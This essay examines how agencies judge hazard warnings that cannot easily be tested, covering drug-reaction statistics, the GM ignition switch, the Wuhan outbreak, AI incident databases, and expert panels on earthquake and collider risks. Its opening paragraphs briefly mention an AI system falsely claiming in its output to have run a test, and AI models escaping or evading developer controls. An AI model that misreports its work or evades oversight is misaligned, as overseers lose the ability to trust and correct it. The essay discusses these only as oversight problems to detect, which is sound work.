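A dangerous capability can be much harder to confirm than a bypassed safeguard. If a model writes instructions for making a pathogen, an ordinary screener cannot tell whether they would work, and testing them would be dangerous and probably illegal. The report could also help an attacker, so it has to go privately to someone qualified to read it. A failed demonstration is weak evidence of safety, because another user may find a better way to draw out the capability.

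When an AI system acts on a computer, it leaves a record that can expose deception. If the system's output describes running a test that does not appear in the log, the statement is false, but the log does not show why the system made it. To investigate, a tester can repeat the task without any instruction that might have encouraged lying, then vary the details to see whether the behaviour persists. Such experiments can separate a mistake from a pattern of misleading statements, but they take longer than reading the log.

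A researcher who expects future AI to escape human control cannot demonstrate this on a system that does not yet exist, but can show that current models have some of the necessary abilities, or make predictions that others can check within a few months. If several come true, an official has a reason to take the longer-term forecast more seriously, as Jones did with the Oslo Report. The predictions support the warning only if people who reject it would not make them too. Even then, correctly forecasting the next model's abilities may be weak evidence of whether people will control a much more capable one.

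An agency that accepted only demonstrations would reject all such forecasts, including any correct ones. It would also have rejected the warnings of the experts who opposed leaded petrol in 1925, because nobody could yet measure what decades of exhaust fumes would do to the public.

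## Pooling many weak reports into one signal

A report that nobody can test may still be useful if other people have sent similar ones. One driver whose engine cuts out on a motorway may have neglected the car. If 200 drivers of the same model report the same problem, a fault in the car becomes the more likely explanation, even though no single driver has proved it.

Suppose a report is 1.5 times as likely to arrive if a hazard is real as if it is not. One report should barely change an official's mind. Twenty independent ones multiply the odds that the hazard is real by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into better than 3 to 1. The calculation fails if all 20 people wrote in because they watched the same television programme. Someone also has to notice that the 20 reports concern the same hazard.

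People who send such reports describe one bad experience, usually on a form the agency provides, and seldom claim to have discovered a hazard. The agency has to work out whether the reports, taken together, contain a warning.

### Drug safety and the proportional reporting ratio

A drug trial usually involves a few thousand patients at most, so a reaction that affects one in 10,000 may appear only after the drug goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore keeps a database of suspected reactions, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write that manufacturers must report to it, while health professionals and patients can choose to.

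Analysts cannot calculate the risk of a reaction from the database, because it leaves out the patients who took the drug and stayed well. Instead, they check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others. Here is an invented example.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
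| All other drugs | c = 4,995 | d = 994,005 | 999,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4.

Liver failure makes up 2 per cent of the new drug's reports, four times its 0.5 per cent share of reports about other drugs. At that lower rate, the new drug would have had about five reports of liver failure instead of 20.

Stephen Evans and two colleagues at Britain's drug regulator set out the usual alert thresholds in 2001. A drug and a reaction deserve a closer look if there are at least three reports of the pair, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance alone would produce, and it would exceed 4 by chance about one time in 20. In the example it is about 45.

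When Evans and his colleagues applied these thresholds to 15 newly marketed drugs, they got 481 alerts. Doctors already knew of 339 of the reactions, and 62 probably came from the disease that the drug was treating. The other 80, or 17 per cent, needed further evaluation. The many known reactions show that the method finds real ones, but specialists still had to sort through all 481 alerts to find the 80 that might be new.

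The ratio is unstable when numbers are small. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of a rare reaction and one arrives, the ratio is 100. The FDA's analysts use a related statistic that pulls such extreme ratios back towards 1 until more reports arrive. This adjustment matters because they check thousands of drugs against thousands of reactions, and some pairs will look alarming by chance.

### What the ratio cannot show

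A high ratio does not show that the drug caused the reaction. Patients who take a diabetes drug will report high blood sugar more often than other patients because they have diabetes. A ratio of 4 also does not mean that patients have four times the usual risk. The same 20 reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million, and a drug with few other side effects will have a high ratio for this one.

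Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of drug reactions never reached a regulator. If people left all reactions to all drugs unreported at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same, because all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion. In practice, people report some reactions much more readily than others, especially after hearing about them in the news.

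Suppose a television programme about the new drug prompts 60 more patients to report liver failure they had suffered earlier. The drug now has 80 such reports out of 1,060, and its ratio jumps from 4 to 15, although nobody else has fallen ill. Publicity about another drug can hide the problem. If a scandal over an old painkiller brings in 15,000 reports of liver failure, the share among all other drugs rises to almost 2 per cent and the new drug's ratio falls from 4 to 1.0. Analysts can correct for this by leaving the painkiller out, but only if they realise what has happened.

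An alert is therefore a reason to read the original reports and look for better data, such as hospital records that also cover people who had no reaction.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had enough reports to find a deadly fault in some General Motors (GM) cars about seven years before GM admitted it. A knee brushing against the keys could turn the ignition out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. Investigators and GM's compensation fund linked the switch to more than 110 deaths.

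The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examines how NHTSA handled the reports it received. Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 public complaints about the GM cars involved. GM also sent it about 2,000 reports of death or injury and 15,600 field reports, which describe faults found by customers, repair shops or GM staff.

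Nearly 78,000 complaints about all makes of car arrived in 2014, or roughly 330 each working day. One employee read them all, but other work took up half his day, so he had less than 45 seconds for each. He forwarded about 10 per cent to eight advanced screeners. He gave engine problems a low priority, which may be one reason he forwarded only 3 per cent of the complaints about the recalled GM cars in roughly the year before the recall.

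Some of the complaints were excellent. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent the agency a copy of her letter to GM. Her car had shut off three times, and a service manager had reproduced the fault by knocking her keychain with his knee. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. She had identified the cause and described a test anyone could repeat in a parked car.

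The reports were hard to pool because people filed the same fault under different headings.

| Date | What the report described | Category |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's knee hit the keys and the engine stopped, twice at 65 mph | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder and the car stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
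| February 2007 | A GM bulletin covered keys turning by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's knee hit the key ring and the ignition went off several times | Electrical |

The agency's contractors chose the category for the first report, and GM chose the other three. An analyst who counted reports in any one category would have found at most one of the four. The first reader estimated that members of the public also named the wrong part in between half and three-quarters of complaints. The online form offered them 18 categories without defining any.

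A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash pooled earlier complaints to help explain it. He searched the public website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and found five complaints of Cobalt ignitions switching off, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or keys. In February 2007 he concluded that the key had probably turned and stopped the air bags from working. GM sent his report to NHTSA that June. Two employees there reviewed it, but neither recorded his explanation.

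That September, a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to open in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. He counted 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. In November a panel of managers rejected his proposal. They believed the air bags had stayed shut because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The auditors attribute this belief to a poor understanding of how air bags work. An air-bag investigator added that the two cars drew complaints at about the same rate as similar models.

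His comparison, which resembled the drug regulators' ratio, probably missed the pattern because it covered only air-bag complaints. Complaints about stalling engines were in other categories. If he had combined the two groups, he might have seen that the same cars were losing power and failing to deploy their air bags.

The panel asked staff to keep watching the problem, but the screener responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 another screener considered reviving the proposal but decided against it because complaints were falling. From 2012, GM sent most of its documents in a newer Word format that the agency's software could not read. Staff reviewed only one of 13 possibly relevant field reports before the recall, and noticed the software problem only afterwards.

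### Would statistics have caught it?

*A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, a later analysis by Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, suggests that software could have raised the alarm. They looked for periods when complaints about a part of a particular model rose above their usual level, and adjusted for each car's popularity so that best-selling models did not trigger alerts merely by having more owners. Their method flagged 19 of the 24 recalled GM vehicles before the recalls, on average 7.4 years early.

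But the method also produced 15,490 alerts from NHTSA complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about 530 a year. Half of them rested on eight complaints or fewer. Many never led to a recall, and nobody knows how many of those pointed to real faults. Jones and colleagues, some of whom work for the company DrivePulse, tested the method on a fault they already knew was real. So the 79 per cent measures sensitivity for one famous defect, and there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

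An agency could still briefly review 530 alerts a year, about two each working day. A person would have to read the complaints behind each alert, as the trooper did, because a rise in complaints does not show what caused it.

### What has changed at NHTSA

NHTSA reorganised its defects office in 2016. According to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), complaints now go to the division that covers the manufacturer, and the division's staff read them daily. The complaints that went to one overloaded reader in 2014 are therefore divided among several teams, and each team sees every kind of fault in the same company's cars. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints and judged that 32,482 (43 per cent) needed further review.

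Staffing in the main divisions of NHTSA's defects office rose from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021. But the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that the defects office was opening no more of its main types of investigation than before. Of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 took longer than their targets allowed. Staff were supposed to give every suspected defect a score so they could compare priorities, but 74 of 182 had none. The auditors also selected the two highest-scoring suspected defects in each of the office's five investigative divisions. More than eight months later, staff were still reviewing five of the ten and had not opened investigations into them.

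Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported that the agency was losing more than a quarter of its staff by July 2025. The volume of complaints has hardly changed since 2014. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations for the year to March 2026, compared with 88 investigations in 2019. Fewer investigations do not necessarily mean that the agency is missing more defects, because manufacturers often recall cars before it formally investigates. There were 1,008 recalls in the year to March 2026, slightly more than the 966 the agency oversaw in 2019.

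### Epidemics and the first reports from Wuhan

The World Health Organization (WHO) pools reports that mostly were not written for it. Its software collects news articles, official notices and posts by disease specialists from around the world, then removes duplicates and sorts the rest by disease and place. Analysts pick out the items that might point to an outbreak. WHO calls these items signals, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, officials said a typical month brought several thousand signals, of which about 300 needed follow-up and about 30 led to an investigation.

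WHO can act on unofficial reports under rules that its member countries revised in 2005, after China was slow to disclose the SARS outbreak. It may ask a government to confirm a rumour, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

In late December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan, Zhang Jixian, saw an elderly couple with an unusual pneumonia. She had their son scanned too, and his lungs looked the same, though he felt well. Another patient with similar scans worked at the city's Huanan seafood market. Zhang reported the cases to her hospital on 27 December, and it informed the health authorities.

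Three days later, internal notices from the city's health commission leaked online. ProMED, an email service run by infectious-disease specialists, asked its readers for more information. On 31 December the commission announced 27 cases. WHO's office in China found the announcement on the commission's website, and WHO's software separately picked up the ProMED message. WHO asked the Chinese government for details on 1 January and again the next day. China replied on 3 January that there were 44 cases, and WHO alerted all its members on 5 January.

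Through screening, WHO noticed the outbreak on the day the city announced it, but the later steps were slower. China took longer than 24 hours to reply. In its public notice of 5 January, WHO passed on the Chinese investigators' preliminary view that there was no evidence of significant spread between people. WHO declared an international emergency only on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought it should have done so on 22 January, when its emergency committee first met.

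Zhang noticed the outbreak because the scans looked alike and the patients had something in common. A count of pneumonia cases would not have revealed it, because 27 cases are very few for a city of about 11 million people in winter.

### AI incident databases

Several groups now collect reports of harm from AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes three main independent databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. All three accept submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for news of AI incidents and classifies what it finds.

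The AI Incident Database groups news articles about the same incident under one number, so ten stories about one crash count once. Volunteers and researchers then label incidents by features such as the kind of harm and who suffered it. There is still no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim suggest separating four stages. A hazard is a dangerous property of a system, and a situation arises when the system meets conditions in which that property could matter. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm.

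These databases show what kinds of harm occur, but their incident counts are much less informative because they depend on what journalists choose to cover. A popular chatbot will also produce more incidents than an obscure one, even if the popular one is safer. A version of the proportional reporting ratio could help correct for popularity by showing whether encouragement of self-harm, for example, makes up an unusually large share of one chatbot's incidents. But this would require reports that name the model and its version, and people who label similar events the same way. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that inconsistent reports cannot support this kind of statistical analysis. GM's ignition switch is an example of what can go wrong.

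### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied how nine American industries handle such reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven points: the goal, who reports to whom, the kind of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

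A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, while one meant to hold companies responsible may punish those who do, so few systems serve both goals. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff can report their own errors to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator mostly cannot use the reports against them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

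The same design did poorly on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might also stay away, because they compete fiercely and already keep technical details to themselves.

Compulsory reporting avoids that difficulty but needs clear definitions. Some American states let companies keep quiet about stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, though California has since passed a reporting law.

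Collecting reports from several groups also helps. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent. Most reports about consumer products never reach the government. In a European survey, 81 per cent of people who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a public authority. If AI users behave similarly, the company that runs a chatbot will hold far more reports than any agency, and an agency that wants to pool them will have to obtain the company's records.

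### When there is only one report

Pooling works badly for an event that has never happened before. If people report only 6 per cent of events, the median rate in studies of drug reactions, an alert that needs three reports would come after an average of 50 events. That may be acceptable for a rash, but not for an AI system that copies itself to computers its developer does not control.

Collecting reports of near misses can help because near misses are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If that held for AI and people reported 6 per cent of them, up to 18 reports would arrive for each harmful event. Nobody knows whether the healthcare figure applies to AI, and some failures may cause harm the first time they occur.

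Collecting near misses also brings in more noise. Gailmard and colleagues advise AI regulators to start with a short, precise list of severe events, because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. A new kind of failure may not be on the list, so they would make reporting compulsory only for the listed events and accept voluntary reports of anything else. CSET also recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. Someone would still have to read the voluntary reports for events that fit no category, since software that counts entries under existing headings cannot find them.

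Drug regulators can investigate some rare and serious events without waiting for reports to accumulate. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of about 60 grave conditions that are often caused by drugs, such as the sudden failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells, and a single report of one can be enough for an expert to investigate. An AI agency could do the same for a report that a model had evaded its developer's controls or helped someone make a biological weapon. It would have very few such reports to check, but each would need a reader who could tell a real failure from a misunderstanding or a hoax.

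## Expert panels that examine an outsider's claim

Institutions sometimes ask a panel of experts to examine a warning that is too technical for one reader to judge and that no quick test can settle. For example, a claim that an earthquake will destroy Lima, or that an experiment might destroy the Earth, draws on several specialities.

Whoever convenes the panel chooses its members and its question. The convener can be a political leader, such as President Kennedy, who had his science advisers study the dangers of pesticides, or the organisation whose project the warning threatens. The claimant may have to hand over data and defend them in person, or may have no part in the proceedings. The panel can find the claim sound, unsound or unresolved. It can usually only advise, so someone else has to decide how to act on its findings.

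### The Peru earthquake hearing

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts, in which the rock around a deep mine suddenly shatters. He believed that earthquakes were the same process on a larger scale. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) describes how Brady applied this idea to Peru, where a magnitude 8.1 earthquake had struck near Lima in 1974. In August 1977 he predicted a magnitude 8.4 earthquake for late 1980, and by June 1978 he expected one of about magnitude 9.2 in late 1981. William Spence of the USGS supported the forecast, which became known as the Brady-Spence prediction and drew some of its authority from his support.

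USGS scientists discussed Brady's prediction of a large earthquake in Peru at a meeting in May 1979. They were unconvinced, because Brady had not published his full theory or shown that it worked. But the agency issued no formal verdict. In April 1980 one of its officials, Rob Wesson, admitted in a letter that nobody had yet challenged Brady directly. He suggested that scientists were reluctant to promise Peru several years without a large earthquake. By then the Peruvian public had heard of the prediction. News had leaked that Peru's Red Cross was asking the United States for 100,000 body bags, and many people blamed the prediction for a fall in tourism.

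The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council examined the claim on 26 and 27 January 1981. The council advises the director of the USGS, who is responsible for issuing warnings of geological disasters. It was meant to settle scientific disputes before they caused public controversy, but this controversy was already more than a year old. The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* reported that Peru's government had asked for the evaluation.

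Brady had expected two days to explain himself, but the chairman, Clarence Allen, gave him and Spence five hours. Nobody had sent the nine council members an account of his newest ideas, which included "cosmological horizons" and equations he compared to Einstein's. Allen stopped him because "no one is understanding what is going on". Some newspapers then portrayed Brady as a brilliant maverick whose mathematics the council could not understand.

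On the second day the members pressed Brady for equations, and he eventually produced a simple one, in which a larger earthquake needed a longer period of warning signs. The members thought this contradicted Brady's own account, in which the signs before a 1971 earthquake in California had lasted about eight years, but those in Peru had lasted only seven and supposedly pointed to a much larger earthquake. When Brady said that temperature and other factors also mattered, Wesson replied that this was why they needed the equation.

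The council said nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day, but that it had "been shown nothing" to support the times, places and magnitudes Brady predicted. The distinction was useful because Lima is at risk and had good reason to prepare whether or not Brady was right.

The verdict did not calm people in Peru. Brady kept changing his dates and at one point predicted a first great shock for 28 June 1981. John Filson of the USGS flew to Lima that week. He heard that bookings at his hotel were down to about a third of normal, and he reported that property values had fallen drastically. No great shock occurred that day. Filson worried that a forecaster who kept moving the date would eventually be right by luck. Spence had disowned the prediction in June, and Brady withdrew it in July.

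Hough reports that three social scientists who wrote a book about the episode saw it as a typical hostile reaction to research that challenges accepted ideas. The hearing was hostile at times, as when Wesson asked how the council could be sure that Brady had not taken his prediction from *The Tibetan Book of the Dead*. But the council's request for an equation was fair, and Hough, who works for the USGS, agrees with its conclusions. If the council had required a written account of the theory beforehand, it could have found the gaps without spending most of the first day trying to follow the talk.

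### Iben Browning and the cost of silence

The council was slow again with Browning's forecast of an earthquake near New Madrid. On 18 May 1990 a consortium that coordinates earthquake planning in the central states asked it to evaluate the forecast. The council declined because it thought the forecast scientifically insignificant, according to *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, whose first author is the same William Spence. The council had treated most of the roughly 300 predictions it had received since 1977 the same way.

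In July the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported that David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed a university earthquake centre in Missouri, thought Browning's method deserved serious study. Reporters could then present the forecast as a dispute between scientists. On 20 September the USGS asked for a full review. A working group wrote it in less than two weeks, and officials released it on 18 October, five months after the original request and less than seven weeks before the predicted date.

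Browning thought that unusually strong tides would trigger the earthquake. The working group calculated that the tidal force on 3 December would be only 0.6 per cent stronger than a peak in 1982 and slightly weaker than one in 1964. No significant earthquake had struck on either of those earlier dates. The tidal force would also add less stress to the rock than changes in air pressure often do. The group estimated the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the region in any two-day period at about 1 in 60,000.

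The panel also checked the forecaster's claim to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. In a recording of his talk, he said only that there would "probably be several earthquakes around the world" at about that time. About 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 occur each year, and strong tides come with every new and full moon, so some earthquakes will coincide with strong tides by chance.

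By October many people had already made up their minds, and schools kept announcing closures after the review came out. Emergency agencies had given out earthquake safety advice without saying that scientists rejected the forecast, which made the forecast seem more credible. State agencies spent $200,000 on their response. Occupancy at a leading Memphis hotel, usually full at that time of year, fell to about 15 per cent. Spence and his colleagues thought people around Memphis still seemed calmer than those elsewhere, and credited Memphis State University, which sent out a rebuttal with its safety advice.

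They concluded that scientists should promptly evaluate any prediction that attracts growing press coverage. The council could not have fully reviewed every prediction. It received about 23 a year, and at two weeks each, the reviews would have occupied a working group for most of the year. Press coverage is a good guide to how much harm a false warning can do if nobody answers it, although Mazur found that it is a poor guide to whether a warning is true.

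### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes the nuclei of gold atoms together. *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, about the danger that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He thought a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the idea, and a reply meant to reassure the public gave them a more serious danger to worry about than Wagner's letter had.

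The laboratory had four physicists, including Wilczek, examine the fears. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three.

The first scenario was that the collisions would form a black hole. The panel calculated that gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force, far too weak to form one.

Another fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, so that a violent collision could start a change that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything. The panel relied on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that collide naturally in space. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, and none had caused a disaster. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the natural total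 gives an upper limit on the risk of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Strangelets were harder to dismiss. A dangerous one would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. This could happen only if strange matter was stable in bulk, if small lumps of it lasted long enough, if a collision could make them, and if they had a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei would repel positive ones. Jaffe and his colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon had survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei caused by cosmic rays hitting its surface.

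The Moon is an imperfect stand-in for a collider. Debris from a cosmic ray moves fast and may break up before it does any harm, while a collider can leave debris almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore looked at collisions in open space, whose slower debris would end up in new stars and make them explode. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". They used the observed number of exploding stars to put the risk over ten years below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

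### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that small figure by the six billion people then alive. The table applies his method to the limits that the two groups of physicists derived.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
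| Exploding stars, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| The Moon's survival, more cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

These are limits, not estimates, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But he argued that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would still go ahead knowing the risk was that high. He was sure no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

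He also found plain mistakes. Dar and his colleagues had written that their result showed RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their limit was a risk of up to 1 in 50 million per decade, and 500 million years is 50 million decades, so it would allow a high chance of destroying the Earth over that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

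Kent compared these limits with British guidelines on nuclear waste, under which regulators would accept at most roughly a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger, so the same standard would allow a yearly risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵. Some people at the laboratories suggested comparing the risk with that of a giant asteroid impact instead, around 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die naturally.

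After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and his colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also said that their case had always rested mainly on the physics that made dangerous strangelets so unlikely, not on the cosmic-ray limits. A critic could get around the limits by assuming, for instance, that strangelets decay before they reach a star, but that assumption would not make RHIC any more likely to produce them. This is a good reply about the size of the danger, but it does not answer Kent's complaint about procedure. He understood that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

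### The review of the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, had to answer similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider. Its management commissioned a review in 2003 and another in 2008. Four of the five scientists who wrote the second worked at CERN.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and a billion on the Sun. They also had to address the possibility of black holes. The Brookhaven panel had thought gravity far too weak to make one, but some physicists later proposed extra dimensions of space in which gravity might be strong enough at the LHC's energies.

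Ellis and his colleagues gave several answers, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Any black hole should evaporate almost at once, although nobody has directly observed this. If it did not evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been harmed. If the black holes were somehow stable and neutral, very dense stars would have trapped them. Any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers can still see these stars. The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

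### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a panel calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the panel's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

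Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument from exploding stars had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real flaw, which was that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to observe it if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

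*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites an extreme example in which Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculated risk that small hardly matters compared with the chance of an error.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Even if the evidence from cosmic rays is worthless, a strangelet disaster would still require all four of the conditions that Jaffe and his colleagues listed. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the evidence is worthless and one in 100 that each condition holds. If the conditions are independent, the risk is 10⁻¹¹, or 0.06 expected deaths. If a single misunderstanding of nuclear physics would make all four true at once, the risk is 10⁻⁵, or 60,000 expected deaths. The physicists' confidence therefore depends on how independent their arguments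 are, as the agency's precision depended on the independence of its readers.

Ord and his colleagues praised the later work on black holes because it used several arguments in turn, but they still thought the LHC needed further study by people from outside physics. Some critics objected that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it harmless. Ord's group replied that nobody has proposed a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it.

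This correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so a small chance of error changes them little. The correction would matter a great deal if an AI developer claimed its system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

### The Charney report

In 1979 Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, joined the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald in warning officials in Washington that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil would heat the planet. MacDonald had advised the government for years and could get meetings that Pomerance could not. They reached President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, who asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the science was sound.

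The academy chose the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead a group of nine, which met for a week in July. The members compared existing results from two teams of climate modellers and looked for any neglected process that could make the warming negligible, but found none. The models gave a warming of roughly 2 to 4°C if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The group allowed for errors in either direction and estimated 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. It also warned that the oceans could delay the warming by decades.

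The estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, also gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Four decades of work by thousands of scientists had mainly narrowed the range.

The panel had a question it could answer in a week, and it gave a range where the evidence did not support a single number. It confirmed the warning, but nobody had to act on the result. A larger academy study in 1983 accepted much the same range and still advised against moving away from fossil fuels yet.

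### The tsunami warning at Fukushima

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, who led a government centre for earthquake research, spoke at a meeting that Japan's nuclear regulator had called to review the safety of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. He was a member of the regulator's own expert panel, so he was not strictly an outsider, but he correctly warned of a danger that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had left out.

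Okamura pointed to the Jogan earthquake of 869, whose huge tsunami had hit the same coast. Japan Press Weekly (2011) reports that he asked TEPCO to reconsider its safety measures, and that the company called the earthquake a subject for historical research. "I find it unacceptable," he said of the omission, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). An official promised to follow up, and the group approved the plant's safety report at its next meeting.

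Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011) quotes a report that the seven panel members assigned to study Daiichi had met 22 times by June 2009, and that none of them was a tsunami expert. The Japan Times (2018) describes court testimony that, nine years before the accident, the regulator had asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami and the company had refused.

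TEPCO did begin to study the question. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the company raised its tsunami defences to about 6 metres in 2009. From that November to the following March, it searched for sand left by the Jogan tsunami, and in January 2011 it reported finding none in the south of Fukushima prefecture. Some of the evidence was therefore still unclear, and asking for more research was not foolish in itself.

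But TEPCO had information that the panel lacked. In 2008 its staff had received a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Okuyama (2024) used court records to show that employees and executives differed widely in how they saw the danger. The company gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

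The panel left the question for later, when it could have asked what to do in the meantime. If such a tsunami comes once in 1,000 years, the chance of one in the 20 months after Okamura spoke was about 0.17 per cent. The Japanese government has estimated that the accident cost more than 20 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion. On those figures, a temporary measure that would have prevented the accident was worth up to about $300 million for those 20 months alone. Moving backup generators to higher ground or sealing their rooms might well have cost less.

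### Differences between the panels

| Panel | Who judged the claim | Speed | How it dealt with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | Scientists chosen by the national academy | Met about two months after the request | Gave a range |
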